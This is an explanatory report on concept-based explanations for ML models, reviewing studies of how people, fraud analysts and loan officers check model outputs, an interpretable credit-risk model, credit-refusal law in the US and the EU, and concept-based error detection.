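People took more time with longer lists of concepts, but they spent less time on each concept and missed more of those that were in the photo. Even with eight concepts, they missed more than a quarter of those present. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), people with 32 concepts saw five photos instead of ten because the full set of photos was too long and overwhelming.

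For the groups with concepts, the last row shows how often their marks gave the highest score to the type the model had predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues selected photos for which perfect marks would always give this result, so all the failures came from marking errors. The concepts gave people little advantage over the example photos, which took less time.

The paper recommends showing no more than 32 concepts, based mainly on participants' preferences. When participants weighed shorter explanations against more accurate ones, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The performance results do not point to a limit at 32, because recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, accuracy in predicting the model's output hardly changed, and nobody had to mark a list longer than 32.

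For someone looking for a wrong concept, recognition is the more important measure, and short lists do better on it. But a short list can leave out the concept that caused the mistake. An interface could first show the few concepts most worth checking and keep the others available.

### From lay people to experts

Ramaswamy and colleagues expect their recognition results to hold regardless of what a person knows about machine learning, because the task only involves looking at pictures. A radiologist's experience with X-rays matters more. She may find a bone spur faster than a lay person would, but a bone spur is also much harder to see than a sofa, so the results for lay people are a poor guide to how many concepts she can check.

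The tendency to leave the controls alone is more likely to carry over. Five of the 12 clinicians never moved a slider, and neither did more than half of the card players who had sliders. About a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants never edited a concept. Expertise does not seem to remove this tendency, so a system that relies on voluntary corrections for safety will probably get too few.

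The gains in accuracy are harder to transfer. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people are unsure of the answer and the concepts are easy to identify. Their two experiments differed in both respects, and one used text while the other used images, so we can't tell which difference mattered. With difficult skin lesions, the diagnosis is uncertain and specialists disagree about the concepts, as the low agreement in the first melanoma study showed. Neither the email experiment nor the sparrow experiment tested that combination.

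Experts' knowledge could also change the result in either direction. A dermatologist can correct a concept more reliably than a lay person, which should make editing more useful to her. But she may recognise a wrong diagnosis without any concepts, in which case the concepts would help her less.

Only an experiment with experts can settle this, and it would have to be large. Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed 340 participants to detect a small effect across their four groups. That is about ten times the average number of participants in the healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed. Fewer clinicians would be enough if each worked with all four levels of support, in random order and with different lesions each time.

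## Payment fraud: concepts for analysts who review transactions

The lay people in the email experiment judged ten messages each. Fraud analysts do similar work for a living, and usually spend about a minute on a case. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at one large online merchant. A model scores every purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). An analyst reviews the ones in between, along with a few that the merchant's own rules flag. She sees the addresses, the items, the device and its location, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the purchase, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

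An analyst's mistakes are more likely to be discovered when she approves a fraud than when she declines an honest purchase. The card's owner will probably dispute a fraudulent charge later, but a declined purchase leaves no charge to dispute, so the merchant may never learn that she was wrong.

### From features to fraud concepts

The usual explanation of a fraud score lists the input features that moved it most. Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, give the example "MCC=7801", a code for a type of business. An analyst still has to work out what the code stands for and why it should matter to this purchase. She would know to look at the address if the explanation instead gave a concept such as "suspicious delivery".

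*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the method, called JOEL. Analysts helped write JOEL's list of concepts. Its broad concepts group more specific patterns, so "suspicious billing shipping" covers malformed names and addresses. A few concepts, such as "good customer history" and "all details match", count in the customer's favour.

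These concepts are harder to check than bone spurs. Two analysts can probably agree that an address is malformed, but "suspicious customer" is close to a final judgment, like "melanoma simulator" in the skin studies.

### Learning the fraud label and the concepts together

Belém and colleagues use a network that scores each purchase on 14 concepts, and its last layer computes the fraud probability from those scores alone. This makes it a concept bottleneck model. They use joint training, one of the three methods tried on the knee X-rays.

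Concept labels are scarce. Merchants have millions of labels recording which purchases turned out to be fraudulent, but nobody has noted why each purchase looked suspicious. The method addresses this shortage in four steps.

1. Experts link the merchant's existing fraud rules to concepts. The rule "user tried *n* different cards last week" points to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment", and a rule about risky products points to "suspicious items".
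2. A program gives every past purchase the concepts of the rules it triggered. A purchase that triggered both of these rules gets all three concepts.
3. Analysts label a small set of purchases by hand.
4. The network learns from the plentiful rule labels and the scarce analyst labels, in one of several combinations.

The JOEL experiment shows how much rule labels differ from analysts' labels. Balayan and colleagues first trained the network on rule labels, using a dataset of 9.3 million purchases. On later purchases labelled by the same rules, its average AUC for the concepts was 0.84. On 561 purchases labelled by three analysts, it was 0.54, barely better than guessing. For "suspicious items", the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.29. The network had mostly learned to predict which rules a purchase would trigger.

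Further training on 1,000 analyst-labelled purchases raised the average AUC to 0.61 and the AUC for "suspicious items" to 0.71. But "suspicious customer" and all three concepts that favour the customer stayed below 0.5. The AUC for "good customer history" was 0.33, so purchases that analysts credited with a good history usually scored lower on that concept than other purchases. An analyst who relied on these scores would be misled about the evidence for approving a purchase. Few of the merchant's rules describe honest behaviour, which may explain the low initial scores. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts also understood some concepts differently.

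### Combining rule labels and analyst labels

Belém and colleagues compared several ways to combine the labels, using about 6 million purchases, of which analysts had labelled about 1,300. They measured fraud detection by the share of frauds caught when the threshold wrongly flags 5% of honest purchases (*recall* at a 5% false positive rate). For the concepts, they used mean average precision, which is high when the concepts the analysts marked get the highest scores. Most figures for these two measures are approximate ranges over many trained models.

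| Training | Fraud recall | Concept precision |
|---|---|---|
| 842 analyst-labelled purchases only | 15% at best | above 50% in six models |
| 4.8 million rule-labelled purchases | mostly above 50% | 20–30% |
| Rule labels first, then a mixture of both | 45–80% | 28–40% or 45–60% |
| Mixture from the start, 10% analyst labels | mostly above 54% | higher than with rule labels only |

In the third row, the two ranges for concepts correspond to smaller and larger shares of analyst labels in the second stage. Belém and colleagues froze the hidden layers during that stage to preserve the network's ability to detect fraud. The best compromise came from a model trained first on rule labels and then on analyst labels alone.

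According to the paper's abstract, the gains over the baseline in the first row were 417.8% for fraud detection and 9.26% for concepts. The fraud gain is weak evidence of the value of rule labels for concepts, because the baseline was trained to detect fraud on only 842 purchases, although the merchant had fraud labels for millions. A fairer baseline would have used the fraud labels for all the purchases and the concept labels for the 842. The gain for concepts is small, and fewer than 500 analyst-labelled purchases remained for setting thresholds and testing.

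The second row also suggests leakage. Those models caught more than half of the frauds, and their last layer received only concept scores, yet the scores matched the analysts' labels poorly. The scores must have contained useful information about fraud, but often under concept names that an analyst wouldn't have chosen. Balayan and colleagues concede that a network with a concept layer doesn't necessarily use the concepts' meaning.

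### Imitating the black box

A merchant may also lose accuracy by switching to a concept model. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) compared three models at a 5% false positive rate. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, caught 68.3% of frauds, compared with 65.6% for an ordinary neural network and 60.6% for a concept bottleneck model.

Bento and colleagues therefore left the fraud model unchanged and trained a second network to predict the concepts and imitate the model's score. The second network's score is a weighted average of the concept scores, with new weights for each purchase. In the published formula, the weights are always positive, so a good customer history can never make a negative contribution to the fraud score, although an analyst would expect it to.

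Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, replace the average with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from concepts to other concepts and to the fraud model's score. For each purchase, a network first gives every concept a starting value u_k. Training pushes these values to be statistically independent of one another. The explainer then follows the arrows and computes each concept score ĉ_k from

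logit(ĉ_k) = b_k + logit(u_k) + Σ_j w_jk · logit(ĉ_j)

where b_k is a constant, the sum covers the concepts with an arrow to concept k, and w_jk is the weight of each arrow. It computes the imitated fraud score in the same way, but without a starting value. Experts can draw the arrows, or an algorithm can look for them in the data, as in the experiments.

DiConStruct measures a concept's effect by computing the fraud score with the concept set to absent and then to present. In the published example, "suspicious device" has the largest effect, and the absence of a good customer history makes other suspicious concepts more likely.

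Moreira and colleagues call this the total effect, but they also say that the other concepts stay fixed, which would leave out any effect that passes through them. Suppose one more unit of "good customer history" directly lowers the fraud log-odds by 0.4 and also lowers "suspicious email" by 0.5 units. If each unit of "suspicious email" adds 0.6 to the fraud log-odds, the total effect is −0.4 − (0.5 × 0.6) = −0.7. With "suspicious email" fixed, the effect is only −0.4.

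The chart of effects adds the sizes of the two changes together, so a reviewer cannot see them separately. If the fraud score is 0.60, and would be 0.30 without the suspicious device and 0.65 with a clear case of one, the chart shows 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The reviewer needs the drop of 0.30 to find a falsely detected concept and the rise of 0.05 to find a missed one.

### What 2,643 labelled purchases contributed

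DiConStruct and ConceptDistil use the same analyst labels. Analysts marked six concepts in 2,643 purchases, of which 1,934 were used to train "concept teachers", 203 to tune them, and 506 to test all the models. The teachers are random forests that also use information from after the original decision, such as a human reviewer's verdict. They estimated the probability of each concept in 460,000 other purchases, and the explainers learned from those estimates. This method replaced the direct link from rules to concepts and seems to have worked better, since a network trained on the estimates reached an average AUC of 0.78 on the test purchases.

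The labels also show how strongly each concept is associated with fraud.

| Concept | Share of honest purchases | Share of frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Good customer history | 27.9% | 14.3% |
| High-speed ordering | 8.5% | 19.8% |
| Suspicious delivery | 20.2% | 31.0% |
| Suspicious device | 8.8% | 20.6% |
| Suspicious email | 18.9% | 30.2% |
| Suspicious items | 17.2% | 22.2% |

About a quarter of these purchases were fraudulent, so even among those with a suspicious device, only about 44% were. No single concept on the list makes fraud more likely than not, which may be one reason a model that has to base its predictions on the concepts catches fewer frauds.

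The reported concept accuracy of about 82.5% is only slightly higher than the 81.7% or so that a program would get by always answering "absent", because a concept is present in 18.3% of the labelled purchases on average. The AUC is better evidence that the explainers learned something about the concepts.

### How closely the explainer imitates the score

Moreira and colleagues define *fidelity* as 100% minus the average difference between the imitated and the real score.

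| Explainer | Imitating a neural network | Imitating LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network without concepts | 97.9% | 90.8% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 96.2% | – |
| DiConStruct, same weights for every purchase | 96.6% | about 92% |
| DiConStruct, weights that vary by purchase | 99.3% | 99.4% |

In the last row, the network that sets the varying weights receives the fraud model's score as an input, so it can set them to reproduce that score even if the concepts had little to do with it. The version that uses the same weights for every purchase is a fairer test of whether the concepts account for the score.

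High fidelity does not mean that the arrows are right either. With fixed weights, a graph with no arrows between concepts reached 96.4% fidelity on the neural network, within the 96.1% to 96.6% range of the graphs found by algorithms.

The figures also depend on how much the scores vary. If all the scores lay between 0.50 and 0.62, an explainer that always output 0.56 would have a fidelity of at least 94%. Moreira and colleagues don't include such a constant in their comparisons. Even a small average error can matter near a threshold. On the merchant's scale of 0 to 1,000, an error of 3.4% is 34 points, more than a quarter of the width of the band that analysts review.

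### Explaining a model or passing through concepts

DiConStruct's main advantage is that the merchant keeps its best fraud model. In Moreira and colleagues' experiments, the concept bottleneck model caught 47.5% of frauds, compared with 63.4% for the neural network. Part of this gap probably comes from the training data, since the concept model learned only from the 460,000 most uncertain purchases. The 5-point gap between the two kinds of network in the ConceptDistil paper may be a better estimate of the difference.

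The disadvantage appears when an analyst reviews a mistake. Suppose the fraud model gives a legitimate purchase a high score, and the explainer attributes this to a suspicious delivery. The analyst finds that the parcel was going to the customer's office. If the fraud model were a bottleneck model, she could switch the concept off and see whether the decision changed. Switching it off in DiConStruct would change only the explainer's imitation of the fraud model. The high score may have come from something else that often accompanies unusual addresses, such as a new device. To find out, she would have to alter the purchase data and run the fraud model again.

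This test is easier with a bottleneck model but still not conclusive, because a leaky "suspicious delivery" score could also contain information about the device. Neither group measured leakage in its fraud models. Moreira and colleagues expect the causal graph to reduce leakage somewhat and leave the measurement to later work.

### Two experiments with the same three analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explannations came from LIME, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Each method listed the six features that most influenced the score, so none was concept-based.

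The researchers took all the purchases from the range where the model was uncertain and selected them so that half were frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same analysts but new purchases, 15% of which were frauds, matching the real rate in that range. They also let the analysts escalate cases and added two kinds of placebo explanation, one with randomly chosen features and the other with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

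| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
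| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. In the second experiment, the score improved accuracy and explanations did not improve it further. One possible reason for the difference is that analysts who are used to a low fraud rate approve too many purchases when half are fraudulent. In the first experiment, they never caught more than 36% of the frauds.

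Accuracy is a poor measure of this work. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. They estimated that approving a fraud costs three times its price and that declining an honest purchase costs 0.8 times its price, including some risk of losing the customer. If p is the probability of fraud, an analyst should decline when

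3p > 0.8(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 21%. If all purchases had the same price, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue. The analysts lost about 9% with the score alone, so their work was worth more than their accuracy suggests. No explanation reduced the loss significantly.

Fewer escalations would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved per purchase, since the researchers added ten minutes for every escalated case and the score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%. Explanations then made the analysts slower again, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

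### Did explanations help with the model's mistakes?

Neither experiment separates purchases with misleading scores from the others. The model also makes no decision in the review band, so an analyst can't wrongly accept one as a dermatologist can accept a wrong diagnosis. The closest measure is the share of frauds that analysts caught, which was 49% with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and the differences were not statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that feature lists help analysts notice fraud.

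The real explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 27% to 36% with a real explanation. LIME produced the most confidence and also the largest loss of revenue. The analysts had less confidence in the placebo explanations, so they could tell that something was wrong, yet they decided about as well as with the real ones.

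With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not assign different people to different conditions. They also presented the explanations in a fixed order, with the placebos last. They suspect that by then the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations, which would have made reviews with placebos faster.

In interviews, one analyst said that explanations could point to data worth a closer look. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and a third double-checked them. The analysts wanted reasons they could easily check against the rest of the purchase data, and information about how accurate similar explanations had been. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, came closer to the latter by showing analysts at a Dutch bank similar past cases. The analysts found this useful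 and easy to use, but given the results for LIME, such ratings are weak evidence that decisions would improve.

Concepts could meet the first wish, because an analyst who sees "suspicious delivery" knows what to verify. But the papers on fraud concepts evaluate the models, not the analysts' decisions, and Balayan and colleagues leave for future work whether the concepts are useful to analysts. The email experiment tested people's decisions, but the participants were not analysts. A trial with analysts could reuse the 2022 design, with randomly chosen concepts as the placebo and enough frauds in each condition to detect a difference of ten points.

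## Credit decisions: grouped risk factors and stated reasons

People who are refused credit usually know about it and can object. US and EU law both entitle them to some account of the reasons, but this helps them contest the refusal only if it describes what the credit model computed. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents a model whose whole calculation a reviewer can follow. The model was an entry in a public challenge set by FICO, a US credit-scoring company.

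### Ten small risk models

The data cover about 10,000 applications by homeowners for credit secured on their homes. Each has 23 inputs from credit bureau records. The label records whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account.

Chen and colleagues sorted the inputs into ten groups, called *subscales*, with one to four inputs each. The "delinquency" subscale has four inputs about late payments, and "trade open time" has three about the length of the credit history. Within a subscale k, each input x_p earns points f_p(x_p) according to the range it falls in, and the points give a partial risk of default:

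r_k = σ(b_k + Σ_p f_p(x_p))

A second layer combines the ten partial risks into one prediction:

r = σ(b + Σ_k α_k r_k)

Here b_k and b are constants, α_k is the weight of subscale k, and σ converts log-odds into a probability, as in logistic regression.

One subscale has a single input, the "external risk estimate", which summarises risk markers from another source. In the published example, an applicant in the lowest range of this estimate has a partial risk of 81.9%. This implies a constant of about −0.29, from which the other risks can be calculated.

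| External risk estimate | Points | Partial risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | +1.799 | 82% |
| 64–70 | +1.017 | 67% |
| 71–75 | +0.269 | 49% |
| 76–80 | −0.326 | 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20% |

The points fall at every step because training constrains them to. FICO asked for such constraints on many of the inputs so that a better record never counts against an applicant.

A subscale is a designed group of inputs. Training fits each subscale to the default label, using only that subscale's inputs, and then fits the weights α_k. No one labels applicants for concepts such as delinquency. A loan officer therefore can't replace a partial risk of 80% with her own reading of the file, as a radiologist can with a bone spur score. She can only correct the inputs, but she knows which inputs the score comes from. The delinquency score uses only four inputs, all about late payments, so it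 can't encode the applicant's other data as a leaky concept score can.

### Accuracy against less interpretable models

Chen, Lin and colleagues compared the model with common alternatives in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). They trained most of the alternatives twice, once on the raw inputs and once on inputs divided into the same kind of ranges.

| Model | Accuracy, raw inputs | Accuracy, inputs in ranges | AUC, inputs in ranges |
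|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Same model without subscales | – | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Dividing the inputs into ranges improved every model that the researchers tested with and without this step, and most of the models then performed about equally well. The subscales didn't lower accuracy or measurably raise it, so the reason to use them is that they make the model easier to review.

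The result may depend on the kind of data. Chen and colleagues point out that people can already understand each of the 23 inputs, and that most algorithms do about equally well on such data. About half of these borrowers defaulted, because the dataset covers people already considered at risk. Even the best model misclassified about a quarter of the borrowers.

### A contested refusal

The applicant and numbers in this example are invented, and the model has only three subscales, for delinquency, length of credit history and use of existing credit:

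s = −3.0 + 2.4 r_delinquency + 1.8 r_history + 2.0 r_use

The lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. The applicant's partial risks are 80%, 45% and 50%, which contribute 1.93, 0.81 and 1.00. This gives s = 0.74, a risk of 68%, so the lender refuses her.

A loan officer reviewing the refusal first looks at the contributions and sees that delinquency counted most. In that subscale, the constant is −0.6, a late payment in the past year adds 1.2 points, and paying on time on fewer than 95% of accounts adds 0.8. The late payment is therefore the main input to check. The applicant says it isn't hers, and the officer finds that it belongs to someone with a similar name.

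| | Partial risk, delinquency | Contribution | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record as received | 80% | 1.93 | 68% | Refuse |
| "Late payment in the past year" removed | 55% | 1.32 | 53% | Refuse |
| Both inputs corrected | 35% | 0.85 | 42% | Approve |

The false entry changed the input at the top of the list and also lowered the share of accounts paid on time. If the officer changes only the top input, the refusal stands, and she may conclude that the error made no difference. She should instead correct the record and recompute every input that depends on it.

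In the real model, an error could affect more inputs. A false late payment may also have lowered the external risk estimate, which the lender can't recompute and has to request again. Removing the applicant's only late payment changes "months since most recent delinquency" from a number to a special code. The training constraints don't cover these codes, so a correction in the applicant's favour could in principle raise her predicted risk.

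Some refusals would stand even if any one factor were corrected. Chen and colleagues give an example with a predicted risk of 95.2%, or log-odds of about 2.99. Delinquency contributes the most (1.973), followed by trade open time (1.947). Without the delinquency contribution, the log-odds would still be about 1.01 and the risk 73%. If the lender's limit were 50%, an error confined to the delinquency inputs could not have caused this refusal, even though delinquency is the first reason listed.

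### When the record is right

Suppose instead that the late payment is the applicant's own. She missed it when her employer closed during the pandemic, and she has since found steady work. The officer has no error to correct, so the objection is to how much weight the model gives the late payment.

Chen and colleagues raise a similar problem: a recent default means different things depending on the applicant's industry and on its timing relative to an economic shock. The invented model has no input for either, so it gives every recent late payment 1.2 points.

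The officer could make an exception for this applicant based on facts outside the model, or the lender could reduce the points for a recent late payment, which would affect everyone who has one. The table shows that setting those points to zero would still leave her at 53%, because the late payment also lowers her share of accounts paid on time, which is a separate input. Anyone who thinks the model is too harsh about a single late payment has to look at both inputs.

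Such a refusal is also hard to show to be a mistake, because the lender never sees whether the applicant would have repaid. Even if the model's 68% risk of default is exactly right, about a third of similar borrowers would repay, so one refused applicant who repays a loan elsewhere is weak evidence of a mistake.

### Similar applicants and general rules

The model's online display adds two kinds of explanation. One is a short rule that holds for everyone in the dataset who meets its conditions. For example, the model predicts a high risk for all 700 people with an external risk estimate of at most 63 and balances of at least 73% of their credit limits. This could reassure an applicant that the model treats similar people alike. But the rule describes only the model's predictions, so some of the 700 may well have repaid.

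The second kind is a list of up to five similar past applicants. In the published example, the model rated all five as bad risks, but one of them, number 1479, turned out to be a good risk. That applicant's oldest account was 150 months old, compared with 49 months for the applicant under review. A loan officer might ask whether that difference matters.

The list includes only people who received the same prediction as the applicant, which makes it less balanced than it looks. It excludes similar people whom the model rated as good risks, although they would be the most useful comparison for someone who doubts the refusal. The first of the five people listed matches the applicant on every value shown, so it may be the applicant's own record.

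FICO ranked the entry first by its own criteria, but the team never learned how FICO had judged it. In a separate evaluation, the challenge organisers gave judges, who could not see the display, partial explanations for four applicants and asked them to predict the model's output. Neither paper tests whether loan officers find more mistakes with these explanations, so the award shows industry interest but not that the explanations improve decisions.

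### What a US lender has to state

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* Failing to reach the qualifying score is not a sufficient reason under the regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

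Under the official *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal factor. This in effect requires faithfulness, so an explainer that only imitates the credit model, as in some of the fraud systems, might not comply.

The comments set no fixed number of reasons but advise that more than four are unlikely to help. Chen and colleagues' list for their 95.2% example has four entries, but two are ranges of the same input, average months in file, so a notice based on the list would contain only three different reasons.

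The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The invented applicant could learn that late payments were a reason, but not that one payment had counted twice or that removing it would reverse the decision. Chen and colleagues describe how such fragments can confuse people. Someone checking their credit score may read praise for using little credit next to a warning about having fewer than five accounts, and can't tell whether opening another account would help.

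The comments also affect which reasons come first. Under them, a lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Chen and colleagues instead rank subscales by their full contribution, which is the same as using a baseline of zero. Suppose applicants who barely passed under the invented model have average contributions of 1.75 for delinquency, 0.85 for use of credit and 0.35 for length of history. If each subscale is treated as one factor, the refused applicant exceeds these averages by 0.18, 0.15 and 0.46 respectively. Her short history becomes the first reason, whereas ranking from zero puts delinquency first. A lender may use another method only if its results are substantially similar to those of the two in the comments, so it would have to check the similarity before using the model's own ranking in its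 letters.

The CFPB also issued guidance on credit refusals based on complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A second CFPB circular (2023) addressed whether lenders that use AI may pick reasons from a sample checklist when those reasons don't accurately identify why they refused someone. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* records the first withdrawal, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) records the second. Withdrawing a circular does not amend Regulation B, and the official comments on accurate reasons make no exception for complex models.

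A separate notice deals with errors in the record. If the refusal relied on a credit bureau's report, the lender must tell the applicant that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute its accuracy with the bureau, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*. The notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and can't explain it, so she has to ask the lender for the reasons. Neither notice helps much in the pandemic case, where the record is correct and she objects to how much weight the lender gave it.

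### The Austrian phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose after a phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave one that could not account for the refusal. It told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

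The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". If the score in the letter differed from the one that led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. This goes further than the US comments, which don't require the lender to describe how a factor affected the decision.

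An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it assigned to each item of her data, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. For the two-layer model, this would be roughly the tables of points. The Court of Justice decided that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the invented applicant, the lender could write that without the late payment her estimated risk would have been 42% instead of 68%, and that it would have approved her.

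A company can't avoid the duty just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court also distinguished errors in the record from objections to the decision. The customer can check her data and have mistakes corrected under other provisions of the GDPR. The explanation is mainly meant to let her express her view of the decision and contest it, a right that applies when the decision is based solely on automated processing and affects her significantly. The applicant whose late payment was recorded correctly could use this right to argue that the payment should count for less, though the Court did not say when a lender would have to agree.

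## Choosing cases for review, grouping mistakes and repairing the model

A refused loan applicant can ask the lender to look again, but a patient whose melanoma the model classified as a mole usually has no reason to object. In live review, someone has to choose which predictions to check before the correct answers are known. One warning sign of an error is a label that doesn't fit the concepts the model predicted for the same case.

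### When the label contradicts the concepts

Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson (2022), in *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability*, built this check into a road-sign classifier. Their network predicts both a sign's class and its concepts, such as a circular shape or the colour red, from the same image. A table lists the concepts that belong to each class. The system flags an error whenever the predicted concepts do not exactly match those listed for the predicted class.

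Checking whether the concepts and the label disagree requires a model that predicts them side by side. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts the label from the concepts, so a wrongly detected concept tends to change the label too, and the two still agree. The newer of the two melanoma systems could diagnose a nevus while also reporting a characteristic typical of melanoma, and a dermatologist could take that as a reason to look again.

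A concept can reveal a confusion between two classes only if one class has it and the other doesn't. With N classes there are N(N − 1) ways to mistake one class for another. If n of the classes have the concept, its *importance score* is the share of these confusions that it can reveal:

importance = 2n(N − n) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose there are only three diagnoses, and that each always has the same concepts, which is much tidier than real skin.

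| Concept | Melanoma | Nevus | Seborrhoeic keratosis | Confusions it can reveal | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | yes | no | no | melanoma–nevus, melanoma–keratosis | 4/6 |
| Pigment network | yes | yes | no | melanoma–keratosis, nevus–keratosis | 4/6 |
| White cysts | no | no | yes | melanoma–keratosis, nevus–keratosis | 4/6 |

Each pair counts twice because either diagnosis can be mistaken for the other. All three concepts score 2/3, but the network and the cysts reveal the same confusions, so using both reveals no more than using one. Karimi and colleagues therefore divide each concept's importance score by its average overlap with the others. This gives the veil twice the overall score of either of the others. The veil and the network together can reveal all six confusions.

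The importance score treats every confusion as equally likely. If nearly all the model's mistakes were between melanoma and nevus, the blue-white veil would be useful and the pigment network useless, even though they have the same importance score.

Even with well-chosen concepts, the check can't detect confusion between two classes that have the same list of concepts. It also misses mistakes where the predicted label and concepts are both wrong but consistent with each other. For example, the network might misidentify a reflection on a mole as a veil and also wrongly predict melanoma. Such mistakes may be common, because both outputs come from the same internal representation.

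The check can also flag correct predictions, since one wrong concept is enough to trigger it even when the label is right. For a model like the one the 12 skin clinicians used, with 22 concepts and 91% concept accuracy, the check would flag about 87% of the correct diagnoses if the errors were independent and each diagnosis had a fixed list of concepts. Real diagnoses don't have fixed lists, though. Some melanomas have no veil, for example. Similarly, an approved payment from a suspicious device isn't a contradiction, because many such purchases are legitimate.

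Karimi and colleagues tested the check on images of 43 kinds of road sign, altered to make classifiers fail. At the strongest alteration, the network misclassified 88 of every 100 images, and the check caught 72 of these mistakes. Flagging images that two ordinary classifiers labelled differently caught 77, and both methods together caught 86. Averaged over three strengths of alteration, the concept check alone caught 62% of mistakes. The results don't include how often the methods flagged correct predictions. When 88% of predictions are wrong, flagging everything would catch every mistake with few false alarms. A clinic's model makes fewer mistakes, and they don't come from images altered to make it fail.

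### Other warning signs

Later methods replace the yes-or-no contradiction with a degree of confidence. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) give every class the same number of concepts and use a vision-language model to score how well each concept matches the image. If each class has ten concepts and seven of the ten highest-scoring concepts belong to the predicted class, the confidence is 0.7. When the highest-scoring concepts come from several classes, the mixture suggests a mistake and shows which classes the model may have confused.

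The improvement over ordinary confidence was small. On ImageNet, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions, the better version of this method also accepted 69% of the wrong ones, compared with 71% for ordinary confidence calculated from the same kind of concepts. With either method, a reviewer who checked only the flagged predictions would miss most of the mistakes.

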